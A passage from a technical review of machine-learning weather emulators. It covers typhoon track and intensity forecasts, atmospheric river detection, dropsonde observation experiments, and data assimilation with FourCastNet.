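Pangu-Weather had the smaller position errors. It also reduced the GSM's tendency to place storms too far west around Japan and stayed accurate for storms that took unusual paths. The improvement at 72 hours was about 18 percent, according to slides that study co-author Kosuke Ito presented at a JMA council meeting in September 2026. An improvement of that size is valuable because JMA's target for 2030 is a three-day track error of about 100 km.

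Forecasting intensity remained a problem, as it is for the GSM, and a few track forecasts were still badly wrong. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore recommend adding Pangu-Weather as one independent member of a consensus, the multi-model average that forecasters often use for tracks.

This result seems to conflict with the Guangdong one. Pangu-Weather beat the GSM when started from JMA states but lost to the GFS when started from GFS states, and neither analysis comes from ECMWF. Evidently, starting an emulator from an analysis from a centre other than ECMWF does not always cancel its advantage. The outcome also depends on how good the competing physics-based model is, and the GFS tracked the 2023 storms about as well as the IFS. The Japanese study does not show how much better Pangu-Weather's tracks would have been with ECMWF's analysis, because it used only one analysis.

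Miyachi and Enomoto (2021), in *Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts Using NCEP-GFS with Initial Conditions from Three Analyses*, ran the physics-based GFS from the analyses of three centres. Its average error in cyclone position was smaller with ECMWF's analysis than with its own. The GFS was not trained on ERA5, so resemblance to training data cannot explain the improvement. ECMWF's analyses probably improve track forecasts because they are more accurate, and emulators trained on ERA5 may benefit further from the resemblance.

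### Adding noise to the starting state

Analyses from different centres differ in many ways at once. Researchers can also take one state, change it by a known amount and see how far the forecast moves. Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, did this with a later version of FourCastNet that uses 73 variables. They began with the ERA5 state for 13 September 2018, shortly before Florence reached the US coast, and added noise to every variable x at every grid point:

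x′ = x + ξ, with ξ drawn from N(0, (βσ)²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the variable, and β sets the noise level, from 0 to 50 percent. They ran 30 forecasts of 84 hours at each level.

The forecast track stayed about as accurate with up to 10 percent noise as it was without noise. The errors grew from 20 percent upwards, though the forecast storm generally moved in the right direction even at 50 percent. The forecast storm was too weak and decayed too early at every noise level, including zero, so the noise did not cause the weakness.

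This test is milder than it looks from the noise percentages, because Lizerbram and colleagues drew the noise independently at each point and most of it cancels in the steering flow. Averaging over 4,000 points shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 63, so a level of 50 percent falls to 0.8 percent. Errors in a real analysis extend over large areas, which is why assimilation needs a background error covariance. If an analysis puts the subtropical high 100 km too far west, the winds around the cyclone are wrong in a consistent way, and averaging does not remove the error.

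Lizerbram and colleagues also tried noise with a non-zero mean, and the forecasts broke down within a few steps. They suspect the cause is the network's fixed input scaling, which relies on each variable having its usual average. But the test was very severe, because even the smallest offset was 2 percent of a variable's mean, which for sea-level pressure is about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth. The test therefore does not show how the network would respond to the much smaller biases of an operational analysis.

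In the last experiment, the network started from purely random numbers. Within 84 hours most variables had turned into smooth, coherent weather patterns, although some humidity values stayed below zero and surface pressure kept much of its randomness. A forecaster therefore cannot conclude from a realistic-looking forecast that the starting state was sound, and the centre has to check the analysis directly.

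### Where extra observations would help most

Aircraft sometimes drop instruments into and around a typhoon to improve the analysis, but they can cover only a small area. Li and colleagues used an emulator to choose that area. Their model was FuXi, from Fudan University, which takes 70 variables at two successive times on a quarter-degree grid. They looked for the small change δx₀ to the starting state that would alter the next day's forecast most:

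maximise ‖M(x₀ + δx₀) − M(x₀)‖, subject to ‖δx₀‖ ≤ ε.

M is the one-day FuXi forecast, and ε limits the energy of the change. The search maximised the change in wind energy in a box around the typhoon's expected position. It used automatic differentiation of FuXi instead of an adjoint. The sensitive area was where δx₀ was largest, usually around the typhoon and the box.

Li and colleagues then tested the choice on 11 starting times from four typhoons between 2020 and 2023. The control forecast began from a poor state, a FuXi forecast made two days earlier. They corrected this state with simulated observations of temperature, humidity and wind, using a 4D-Var system built around FuXi, and measured how much the track error fell over the first 24 hours.

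| Location of the observations | Number, relative to the full grid | Mean reduction in track error, first 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full one-degree grid over East Asia and the nearby ocean | 100% | 53% |
| Sensitive area only | 5.9% | 56% |
| Random points in the whole region | 5.9% | 46% |
| Random points outside the sensitive area | 5.9% | 27% |

A few well-placed observations worked as well as about seventeen times as many observations. In two of the cases, observations outside the sensitive area made the early forecast worse than the control. After the first day, observations from the full grid gave the best tracks, and those from the sensitive area were about 6 percentage points behind. This is unsurprising because Li and colleagues had chosen the area for its effect at 24 hours.

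In one forecast for Typhoon Chanthu in September 2021, the control moved the storm north too quickly. Assimilating observations from the sensitive area or the full grid weakened the northward steering flow, while assimilating either random set strengthened it.

Real flights would probably bring smaller gains, so the ranking of the locations is more convincing than the percentages. Li and colleagues took their simulated observations from ERA5 with very little noise added, used an emulator trained on ERA5 and scored the tracks against ERA5. Their background was also two days old, whereas an operational one is usually only hours old and has less error to remove.

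### Disagreement about sensitivity

In *How Initial Perturbations Affect AI-Driven Tropical Cyclone Predictions?*, Zhu and An (2026) changed the position and strength of cyclones in Pangu-Weather's starting state. They describe both track and intensity forecasts as highly sensitive to these changes, which conflicts with Shi and colleagues' finding on intensity. Changing a storm's central pressure by 1 to 3 hPa made forecasts diverge in the northwest Pacific but had little effect in the Atlantic, where the differences would normally grow in a physics-based model. Moving a storm by 50 km also produced unexpected responses in both oceans.

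Researchers also dispute whether emulators reproduce the butterfly effect, the growth of tiny differences into large ones. Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, reports that Pangu-Weather's tracks can be sensitive to small changes under certain conditions, using the example of Typhoon Khanun, which followed a zigzag path in 2023. When the steering flow is weak or close to changing direction, a small difference can change a storm's path. Florence had no such turning point in the noise test.

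Much of the disagreement comes from how the starting state was changed. Random noise at single points mostly cancels out, shifting or deepening a storm makes a local but organised change, and two centres' analyses differ across whole weather systems. The differences between analyses are the most relevant to operational forecasts, and in Guangdong they had a large effect on track. The weak response to small changes matters more for ensembles, because a centre will underestimate the uncertainty in a storm's path if forecasts from slightly different starting states stay too close together.

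### Errors that a better analysis does not remove

Emulators learn what cyclones look like from ERA5, where cyclones are too weak compared with best tracks, the records of each storm's position and strength that forecasters compile afterwards from all available observations. Shi and colleagues found that, for storms with observed winds above 51 m/s, winds reached at most about 35 m/s in ERA5 and about 30 m/s in Pangu-Weather's forecasts.

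ERA5 also underestimates the strength of intense storms when strength is measured by pressure. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) had to adjust the Category 1 to 5 hurricane scale for ERA5, counting a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. By comparison, four storms in Shi and colleagues' sample had observed pressures of 915 hPa or lower. Even with the relaxed threshold, Sun and colleagues found only 20 Category 5 storms in ERA5 for 2018 to 2023, while the real world averages five to seven a year.

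Training on squared error weakens the peaks further. Suppose a starting state leaves a cyclone equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 60 m/s in the town it hits and 10 m/s in the other. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 50 m/s in both towns, a total squared error of 5,000, so its average is 2,500. A forecast of 35 m/s for both towns is always wrong by 25 m/s in each, a total squared error of 1,250. Training therefore favours the blurred forecast, although it describes a storm that cannot occur. A more accurate analysis at forecast time does not remove the smoothing, because the network has already learned how much to smooth.

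In the ECMWF study *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of the AIFS that all started from the same IFS analyses. They trained the first only on ERA5, to predict six hours ahead. They fine-tuned the other two on operational analyses, one with single six-hour steps and the other with rollout. In rollout, the network forecasts several steps in a row, here up to 72 hours, and training penalises the errors at every step. Cyclone positions are less certain at 72 hours than at six, so rollout encourages the network to smooth its forecasts more.

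They scored the forecasts against best tracks for storms around the world from 2022 to 2024:

- **ERA5 only:** track errors were similar to the IFS's, but storms were clearly too weak from 12 hours onwards.
- **Fine-tuning with rollout:** tracks were much better than the IFS's, but storms were far too weak. This is how ECMWF trains the operational AIFS Single.
- **Fine-tuning without rollout:** most of the improvement in track remained, and beyond 36 hours the central pressures were more accurate than the IFS's.

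For Cyclone Mocha in May 2023, the AIFS trained without rollout forecast a central pressure of 946 hPa four days ahead, against an observed 944. The IFS forecast 959, and the AIFS trained with rollout forecast 971. Both AIFS forecasts started from the same analysis, so the 25 hPa difference between them came from training. However, training without rollout lowers the AIFS's accuracy on general measures such as 500 hPa geopotential.

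A second network can also correct intensity afterwards. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes AIFS-TC, which learns the errors the AIFS usually makes. It uses the forecast track, intensity and surrounding fields, and its results for storms of the 2025 season were comparable to leading operational guidance. The AIFS output must therefore already contain much of the information needed for a good intensity forecast, even though its storms are too weak.

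Storms stronger than any in the training data are harder to forecast. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing every ERA5 state with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, which took out roughly the Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. They trained one version of FourCastNet on the remaining data and two for comparison, one on the full data and one on data with the same amount removed at random. They trained five copies of each version from different initial weights and ran each copy from 51 slightly different starting states for each of the 20 Category 5 storms.

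The versions trained on strong storms predicted the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without them predicted a minimum pressure barely below 980 hPa. Its tracks and its scores for ordinary weather were about as good as the others', so the usual measures didn't reveal the failure.

Sun and colleagues also started forecasts one day after each storm had passed the 988 hPa threshold, when the starting state already contained a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the reduced training data. The emulator immediately weakened the storm towards pressures found in its training data. Better assimilation could not have fixed these forecasts, because the analysis already contained the strong storm.

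The failure was less severe when the network had trained on strong storms elsewhere. Versions trained without strong storms in just the western Pacific or just the North Atlantic still predicted strong intensification there, and the pressure in many of their storms fell well below 970 hPa. Training on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, probably because they form differently. Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, which takes little compute to train, but they expect other emulators with the same basic training to share the limitation.

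### Training on best tracks as well as analyses

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones uses its training data to address the weakness of ERA5's storms. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* on 6 August 2026, the developers trained one network on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on best tracks for almost 5,000 storms. The network forecasts the global weather and each cyclone's track, intensity and wind extent. Because its training includes best tracks, it can learn intensity from observed strengths instead of the weaker winds in the gridded fields.

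Google DeepMind reports a gain of more than 24 hours of lead time over other leading models for all three quantities, for storms in 2023 and 2024, so a three-day forecast was about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At three days, the position error was around 100 km and the intensity error around 11 knots, or 5.7 m/s. Pangu-Weather's three-day intensity error in Guangdong was about 16.5 m/s, though for different storms. If errors double in about a day, a centre would have to halve the error in its analysis to gain as much lead time from assimilation.

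The result also weakens the argument that intensity forecasts are poor because the grid is too coarse. WeatherNext Cyclones uses a 28 km grid, like Pangu-Weather, and a smaller version with a 111 km grid also does well. A coarse starting state evidently contains enough information about a storm and its surroundings for a useful intensity forecast, provided the network has learned how that information relates to the storm's real strength. Google DeepMind says that researchers do not yet fully understand how the models do this.

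WeatherNext Cyclones has learned to make better use of an analysis, but it still needs a complete global state to start from. The instructions in Hugging Face's *weathernext-cyclones*, a version of the released model for a widely used software library, give ECMWF's HRES analysis as an example input. Google DeepMind has published a comparison with other models, but it does not show how much accuracy WeatherNext Cyclones would lose with a poorer analysis.

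Google DeepMind has since updated the system it runs for forecasters, and in 2026 it produces 1,000 possible forecasts for each cyclone instead of 50. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September the system had predicted tracks better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Lowry's figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center and a co-author of the *Nature* paper.

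The Atlantic part of that record contained only storms weaker than hurricanes. The season's first hurricane, Isaias, formed in October and made landfall near Destin, Florida, at Category 2. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first forecast one towards southeastern Louisiana. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that not all other AI models did as well.

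## Atmospheric river forecasts and the observations behind them

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of air that carries a large amount of water vapour, usually along the cold front of a mid-latitude storm. *West-WRF AI 2-km* (Rouzegari, Afzali Gorooh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical river as 2,000 km long, 400 to 800 km wide and up to 3 km high. When a river reaches a mountain range, the air rises and cools, and much of the vapour falls as rain or snow. The US West Coast gets 50 to 75 percent of its yearly precipitation between November and March, much of it from atmospheric rivers.

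Forecasters usually look for rivers in maps of integrated vapour transport (IVT), which combines humidity and wind through the depth of the atmosphere:

IVT = (1/g) |∫ q v dp|

Here q is the mass of vapour in each kilogram of air, v is the horizontal wind, p is pressure and g is the acceleration due to gravity. IVT, in kg per metre per second, is the mass of vapour that crosses each metre of a line every second. An atmospheric river 500 km wide with an average IVT of 400 carries 200,000 tonnes of water a second, roughly the flow of the Amazon.

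Atmospheric rivers are hard to capture in the analysis because their vapour lies low over the ocean, where there are few weather stations or balloons. Satellites observe the ocean, but *Evaluation of 2026 AR Recon Observations* (Zheng, 2026) points to gaps in the data within and near the rivers.

Even a river only 400 km wide spans about 14 points of a quarter-degree grid, so an emulator can represent it, unlike the core of a cyclone. But its edges are sharp, and *Atmospheric Rivers in Machine Learning Weather Models* (Swenson, Moore and Mahoney, 2026) suggests that the usual training objective may handle such steep gradients badly. Most emulators also predict wind and humidity separately, and users calculate IVT afterwards, which can make IVT too low. Suppose a river is equally likely to cross a point or miss it. If it crosses, the humidity there is 10 g/kg and the wind is 30 m/s, a product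 of 300. If it misses, the values are 4 g/kg and 10 m/s, a product of 40. The average product is 170, but a network that predicts the average of each variable gives 7 g/kg and 20 m/s, a product of 140.

The first FourCastNet did not predict enough variables to calculate integrated vapour transport (IVT), so Pathak and colleagues used total column water vapour to show an atmospheric river that reached northern California in April 2018. That field shows where the moisture is but not how fast it is moving. They planned to add IVT to later versions.

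### Lower errors and missed rivers

*Physics-Based Versus AI Weather Prediction Models* (Davis, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares atmospheric river forecasts from physics-based and AI models. *Can data-driven weather models accurately forecast atmospheric rivers?* (Lopez-Marti, Olivetti and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison globally. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) includes atmospheric rivers in a set of test cases for several kinds of dangerous weather. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) evaluates forecasts of the rain and snow that atmospheric rivers produce.

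| Study | Region and period | Starting state of the emulators | Physics-based forecasts | Scored against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | US West Coast, November 2023 to March 2024 | Not specified in their slides | HRES | ERA5 |
| Lopez-Marti and colleagues | World, 2020 | HRES analysis | HRES | ERA5 |
| McGovern and colleagues | Selected rivers that reached land, 2020 to 2024 | HRES analysis | HRES | ERA5 |
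| Vicens-Miquel and colleagues | World, April 2021 to December 2024 | HRES analysis | GFS and GEFS, from NOAA's own analyses | IMERG satellite precipitation |

Davis and colleagues tested Aurora, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet on 152 daily forecasts. The AI models often had lower RMSE than HRES for individual variables, but HRES was better at detecting atmospheric rivers for the first four days. After that, Pangu-Weather matched HRES and the others were slightly behind. Aurora had some of the lowest RMSE values but was the worst at detecting atmospheric rivers.

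Conference slides on the same project, by Davis, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Do AI models produce better atmospheric river forecasts than physics-based models?*, explain how they counted detections. A program outlined the rivers in each forecast and in ERA5, and located the centre of each one. A forecast river counted as a hit if its centre was within 1,000 km of the centre of a river in ERA5. One of the scores was the critical success index (CSI):

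CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A 500 km limit gave similar results. For the first four days, the atmospheric rivers that the emulators did match came ashore at about the same latitudes as those in HRES.

A forecast can have a low RMSE and still miss a river because RMSE counts the error from a displaced river twice, once where the river should be and once where it should not. In a simple example, 20 points lie 100 km apart along a line, and IVT is 600 at the four points inside a river and 100 elsewhere. A forecast that places an otherwise perfect river 400 km too far along the line is wrong by 500 at eight points, so its RMSE is 316. A second forecast spreads the same extra IVT over twelve points centred on the true position, so it predicts 267 at each and has an RMSE of 183. With a detection threshold of 400, however, the second forecast contains no river, while the first scores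 a hit under either distance limit. Even a forecast of 100 everywhere would have a lower RMSE, 224, than the forecast with the displaced river.

Emulators tend towards the second kind of forecast because their output is smoothed. Swenson and colleagues found that atmospheric rivers over the North Pacific were slightly too weak and too small in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, compared with both a reanalysis and physics-based forecasts. Aurora's poor detection is also consistent with the very smooth fields that participants saw in NOAA's spring experiment. Davis and colleagues suggest two further causes: coarser grids than that of HRES, and too few West Coast rivers in the training data.

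Scoring against ERA5 probably favours the emulators, which learned the structure of atmospheric rivers from it, but HRES still detected the rivers better. The comparison also depends on the emulators' starting state. If they started from ERA5 at midnight, they had six more hours of observations than HRES, which would make HRES's early lead more impressive. If they started from the GFS analysis, that could have made their forecasts worse, as it did for Pangu-Weather in Guangdong.

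### Different definitions of a river

Lopez-Marti and colleagues removed this uncertainty by using forecasts that all started from the same conditions. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had IVT errors similar to or slightly lower than those of HRES, particularly in the tropics and at shorter lead times. All three models underestimated the strongest transport, but GraphCast and Pangu-Weather underestimated it more than HRES did.

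The ranking for detection depended on the detection program. Lopez-Marti and colleagues used three:

- **350-IVT** uses a fixed IVT threshold.
- **TempestExtremes** looks for places where IVT stands out sharply from its surroundings.
- **PIKART** compares IVT with a threshold that varies with the large-scale conditions, and has the strictest requirements for a river's shape.

No model was consistently best across the three detection methods. With PIKART, HRES had a clearer advantage, mostly outside the tropics and at shorter lead times. In the longer forecasts, PIKART detected too many atmospheric rivers and TempestExtremes detected too few. Lopez-Marti and colleagues think that smoothing removes the sharp contrasts TempestExtremes needs. PIKART's threshold adjusts to a weaker field, but the method can count a broken-up river as several.

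Storm Dennis brought an atmospheric river to the British Isles on 15 February 2020, and the United Kingdom had its third-wettest day on record. The choice of model mattered less for this damaging storm. All three models forecast the river's main features up to five days ahead, but at ten days the forecast river could look entirely different from the real one.

McGovern and colleagues got results more favourable to emulators. They measured the overlap between the forecast and ERA5 rivers by dividing the area the two shared by the total area the two covered. AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather beat HRES in almost all cases. The emulators also placed the centre of the landfalling river more accurately than HRES in North America, but not in Europe or Australia, where there were fewer rivers to test.

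These forecasts also started from the same analysis as HRES, so a better starting state does not explain the emulators' success. The choice of cases might explain part of it. McGovern and colleagues selected atmospheric rivers that had occurred and reached land. To catch models that forecast extremes too often, they added ordinary days to the tests of heat, cold and severe storms, but not to the test of atmospheric rivers. Google DeepMind had also fine-tuned this version of GraphCast on HRES data up to 2021, so its training data covered some of the earlier cases.

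A forecast with high overlap can also have a serious local error. In one three-day forecast for North America, AIFS came closer to the observed river than the other two emulators, but it missed an area of intense transport into British Columbia that HRES predicted.

### Rain and snow from rivers

Precipitation is what affects people, and it depends on mountains and cloud processes as well as on IVT. Vicens-Miquel and colleagues compared forecasts of 24-hour precipitation totals with satellite estimates for 3,564 atmospheric rivers. The correlations for GraphCast and AIFS were above 0.70 one day ahead and fell to between 0.27 and 0.29 by day ten. Those for the GFS and the average of the GEFS ensemble stayed below about 0.13 throughout.

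If these numbers are right, a one-day GFS forecast places an atmospheric river's rain less accurately than a ten-day GraphCast forecast. That is hard to believe, especially because the GFS had about the right mix of light and heavy totals on day one. An error in matching the GFS data to the satellite data in time or space could destroy the correlation without changing the mix. The comparison is weak evidence until another group reproduces it. Even then, part of the difference could come from ECMWF's analysis, which only the emulators used.

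The emulators alone placed heavy precipitation fairly well but predicted moderate and heavy totals too often, and by day ten they underestimated the heaviest totals. The real excess may be larger, because Vicens-Miquel and colleagues kept the highest satellite value in each grid square instead of the average, which makes the forecasts look drier by comparison.

AIGFS and the GFS start from the same analysis. Tallapragada of NOAA scored both models' precipitation forecasts for the US West Coast and the whole country against an analysis based on rain gauges and radar. He concluded in a 2026 workshop presentation that AIGFS does not yet forecast precipitation well. He suggests that its training data contained too few heavy events and that its grid is too coarse for the smaller ones.

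### Dropsondes as an independent check

ERA5 is a convenient reference for IVT but not an independent one for networks trained on it. Dropsondes give a better check. Aircraft release these instrument packages over the ocean, and IVT can be calculated directly from the temperature, humidity and wind they measure as they fall.

Rouzegari and colleagues used about 2,360 dropsondes from three winters, 2020–21 to 2022–23, to test West-WRF AI 2-km. The Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E) in San Diego helped develop this emulator for the western United States. Its grid points are 2 km apart there and over part of the nearby Pacific, and about 31 km apart elsewhere. The team started with a network trained on 40 years of ERA5 and fine-tuned it on a detailed regional reanalysis.

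At 24 hours the emulator's error in integrated vapour transport (IVT) was 124 kg per metre per second, compared with 128 for West-WRF, a physics-based regional model driven by HRES forecasts. At 120 hours the errors were 183 and 199. When checked against 526 rain gauges, the emulator's error for six-hour rainfall at 72 hours was 2.54 mm, compared with 2.79 mm for the IFS and 3.03 mm for West-WRF.

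Rouzegari and colleagues started the emulator from reanalysis data, which they warn may have given it an advantage. West-WRF's IVT error grew by about 0.74 an hour between 24 and 120 hours. At that rate, the gap between the two models at 24 hours equals five or six hours of lead time, which the six extra hours of observations in ERA5 at midnight could account for. The gap at 120 hours equals about 22 hours, which is harder to explain in the same way. A live test from operational analyses would settle the question.

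The fine grid does not improve every score. At 120 hours, the 2-km emulator had a CSI of 0.135 for heavy rain at the gauges, compared with 0.186 for an earlier version with a 6-km grid. Sharp bands of rain are easy to misplace, and a misplaced band counts as both a miss and a false alarm. But in a forecast made four days before the atmospheric river of 31 December 2022, the 2-km version reproduced two cores of intense rain that the 6-km version had blurred, and its error for that day was 28 percent lower.

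### Forecasts with and without the dropsondes

The dropsondes came from Atmospheric River Reconnaissance, a programme led by CW3E with NOAA as a partner. Its crews made 367 flights and released 9,050 dropsondes in the winters of 2016 and 2018 to 2026, according to Zheng. Meteorologists and flight directors plan the flights together, and the programme also collects data from drifting buoys and balloons (Ralph, 2026, *Atmospheric River Reconnaissance*).

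Weather centres assimilate these measurements. To find out how much they help, researchers run a data-denial experiment: they repeat the assimilation and the forecast without the dropsondes and leave everything else the same. Any difference between the two forecasts then comes from the missing data. The physics-based results include the following:

| Model and period | Quantity | Improvement with dropsondes |
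|---|---|---|
| GFS, winter 2026 | IVT at landfall, 24 hours ahead | 3.6% lower error |
| GFS, winter 2026 | IVT at landfall, 120 hours ahead | 6.9% lower error |
| GFS, winter 2023–24 | Precipitation above 13 mm and above 25 mm, western US | 1.6% to 3.2%, depending on the score |
| GFS, forecast from 14 February 2026 | 24-hour precipitation in a selected area | About 17% lower error |
| MPAS, forecast from 7 February 2026 | IVT, 48 hours ahead | 15.0% lower error |
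| MPAS, forecast from 7 February 2026 | Precipitation, 24 to 48 hours ahead | 15.6% lower error |

Tallapragada presented the GFS results, and Zheng presented the others, which come from MPAS, a physics-based research model. The seasonal averages are a better guide to the usual benefit than the single forecasts, which the presenters chose as illustrations.

Tallapragada scored the IVT forecasts against GDAS, the system that assimilates the dropsondes for the GFS, which favours the forecasts that used the dropsondes. The two February precipitation forecasts don't have this problem, because both presenters scored them against Stage IV, a US precipitation dataset made from radar and gauges. Earlier GFS experiments also produced better starting states and more accurate West Coast precipitation forecasts (NOAA, 2025).

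Dropsondes also help the analysis by providing a reliable reference for correcting biases in satellite radiances, so their influence extends well beyond the flight paths. *Impact of Atmospheric River Reconnaissance Dropsonde Data* reports that the GFS assimilated 5 to 10 percent more microwave radiances from the lower and middle levels of the atmosphere over the northeast Pacific and North America when it used dropsonde data.

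Adding observations does not always improve an analysis. In Zheng's experiments covering 43 observing periods in the 2026 season, dropsondes improved the starting state in 75 percent of the periods, made little difference in 20 percent and made it worse in 5 percent, or about two periods. Zheng attributes the problem to the assimilation system, whose background error covariance and ensemble both need improvement. As a result, a correct measurement at one point can produce wrong corrections around it.

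The system also treats all observations as if they were made at the central analysis time. In a wind of 30 m/s, vapour travels about 216 km in two hours, which is more than half the width of a narrow river. The system can therefore assign a correct humidity value from a dropsonde released two hours before the analysis time to the wrong part of the river. 4D-Var reduces this problem by using each observation at its own time.

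A more accurate estimate of the atmosphere over the ocean may not improve the forecast of rain on land, because a correction that is right over water may no longer be right once the air has crossed mountains more than 2 km high. Zheng lists this as an open question.

### Whether emulators benefit as much

No research group appears to have published a test of an emulator with and without the atmospheric river dropsondes, so the benefit for emulators is inferred from results with physics-based models.

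The closest evidence comes from ECMWF. *A comparison of observing system experiments* describes how IFS and AIFS forecasts changed when researchers withheld whole classes of observations. Losing conventional data, such as balloon and surface measurements, did the most damage in the Northern Hemisphere for both models. Losing conventional data, microwave radiances or infrared radiances tended to degrade AIFS forecasts more than IFS forecasts. In the tropics, the percentage increase in error was up to twice as large for the AIFS as for the IFS.

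Part of that difference arises because the AIFS has its largest advantage over the IFS in the tropics, so the same added error is a larger percentage of its smaller total error. The study also tentatively links the effect of losing conventional data to a shift in the distribution of the AIFS's input away from that of its training data. Even so, the AIFS's extra losses were smaller than its overall advantage over the IFS.

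These results suggest that emulators use the information that observations add to an analysis, and dropsondes are conventional observations. But ECMWF removed entire classes of data worldwide, while a reconnaissance flight changes the analysis in one region. Some of that change may be too fine to represent on an emulator's coarser grid and 13 or so levels. If the emulator then smooths the river, correcting its peak may have little effect on the forecast. Corrections to the river's position, or to the winds that carry it, should be better preserved, as the cyclone tracks suggest.

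The best place to fly may also differ for an emulator. NOAA aims to choose flight locations with the help of ensemble forecasts, which show where an error in the starting state would affect the forecast most. An emulator may be sensitive to errors in other places. The FuXi experiments on typhoons showed that researchers can calculate those places from the emulator itself, and a similar calculation for atmospheric rivers could show whether the present flights suit both kinds of model.

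## FourCastNet with three-dimensional variational assimilation and Typhoon Mawar

An emulator could supply the background for assimilation with far less computation than a physics-based model. Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett (2024) tested this with the first version of FourCastNet in *Data Assimilation with Machine Learning Surrogate Models*. They used a single graphics processor to run the emulator inside a 3D-Var scheme for all of 2023, with an analysis every six hours.

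When FourCastNet runs on its own output for long, its fields drift away from the real atmosphere and eventually become physically impossible. The experiment tested whether a modest number of observations could prevent this for a year, and whether the resulting analyses were good starting states for forecasts.

### Observations taken from ERA5

Adrian and colleagues treated ERA5 as the true atmosphere and made their observations by sampling all 20 FourCastNet variables from it at regularly spaced grid points. They then added random noise with a standard deviation equal to 1 percent of each variable's own. For example, if a temperature varies around the globe with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees.

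They ran the experiment with four spacings:

| Spacing | Distance at the equator | Values per cycle | Share of the state observed | Outcome over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 222 km | 324,000 | 1.56% | Stable |
| 2.5° | 278 km | 207,360 | 1.00% | Stable |
| 4.5° | 500 km | 64,000 | 0.31% | Stable |
| 5° | 556 km | 51,840 | 0.25% | Broke down after about 150 days |

The thinned values are far fewer than the roughly 15 million real observations that ECMWF uses in six hours, but each is an almost exact reading of one of FourCastNet's input variables. ERA5's assimilation system has also already checked and combined the real measurements behind each value.

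### The assimilation scheme

Each cycle begins with a six-hour FourCastNet forecast from the previous analysis. A smoothing step then replaces each value with a weighted average over a four-by-four block of grid points, about one degree across. Without smoothing, the run with 4.5-degree observations began to break down on 5 January, after about four days. The breakdown started in the far north, and this version of FourCastNet is known to be unstable near the poles.

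The scheme then corrects the smoothed forecast with the gain formula from the first section, K = B Hᵀ (H B Hᵀ + R)⁻¹. Adrian and colleagues chose a background error covariance B that simplifies the calculation. It gives every variable an error variance of 0.5, everywhere and on every day, in units where each variable has a variance of 1. Errors at neighbouring points are correlated, but the correlation falls to zero before the next observed point, so H B Hᵀ + R is diagonal. With observations two degrees apart, inverting this matrix takes about 10⁵ operations instead of 10¹⁶.

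At an observed point the gain is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.0001), or 0.9998, so the scheme almost completely replaces the forecast with the observation. The correction shrinks quickly with distance. Suppose the forecast is wrong by the same amount throughout a square with an observed point at each corner. According to the formula for B, the scheme removes about 74 percent of the error at the center if the square's sides are 2 degrees long, about 2 percent if they are 4.5 degrees, and less than 1 percent if they are 5 degrees.

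When observations are sparse, most of the grid gets almost no direct correction, and FourCastNet's forecast has to carry the information there. A 20 m/s wind moves air about 430 km in six hours, nearly the distance between observations spaced 4.5 degrees apart.

### Why errors need not accumulate

Adrian and colleagues also proved a theorem about when such a scheme stays accurate. Let F be the true change in the atmosphere over one cycle and F_s the emulator's version of it. The theorem has two conditions, which must hold for every possible state x:

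‖(I − KH) DF(x)‖ ≤ λ, with λ < 1,

‖(I − KH)(F_s(x) − F(x))‖ ≤ ε.

DF(x) is the matrix of derivatives of F, which describes how small differences between two states grow or shrink during a cycle. I − KH gives the part of an error that remains after the correction. The first condition therefore requires that a cycle of real weather followed by a correction always shrinks differences to at most λ times their original size. The second limits how much of the emulator's error over one cycle remains after the correction.

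If γ is the size of the observation noise, the average error of the analyses in the long run is at most

c (γ + ε) / (1 − λ),

where c is a constant. The proof compares the emulator's analyses with those of an imaginary 3D-Var scheme that uses the true F. In each cycle the gap between them shrinks by the factor λ, and the emulator adds at most ε. The total can never exceed ε(1 + λ + λ² + …), which equals ε / (1 − λ). The same argument limits the effect of noise.

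For a simple example, take a single quantity whose error grows by a factor of 1.2 every six hours, which is about a doubling each day. The emulator adds an error of 0.1 per step, the observations are perfect and the gain is 0.5. Each cycle turns an error e into

0.5 × (1.2e + 0.1) = 0.6e + 0.05.

With assimilation, an initial error of 1 falls to 0.65, 0.44, 0.31 and then 0.24, and it eventually settles at 0.05 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.125. With the same emulator but no assimilation, the error rises from 1 to 1.3, 1.66 and then 2.09, and it keeps growing without limit.

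The result depends heavily on λ. With a gain of 0.2, λ is 0.96 and the error settles at 2, sixteen times as high. With a gain below one-sixth, the error grows faster than the corrections reduce it, so it never settles.

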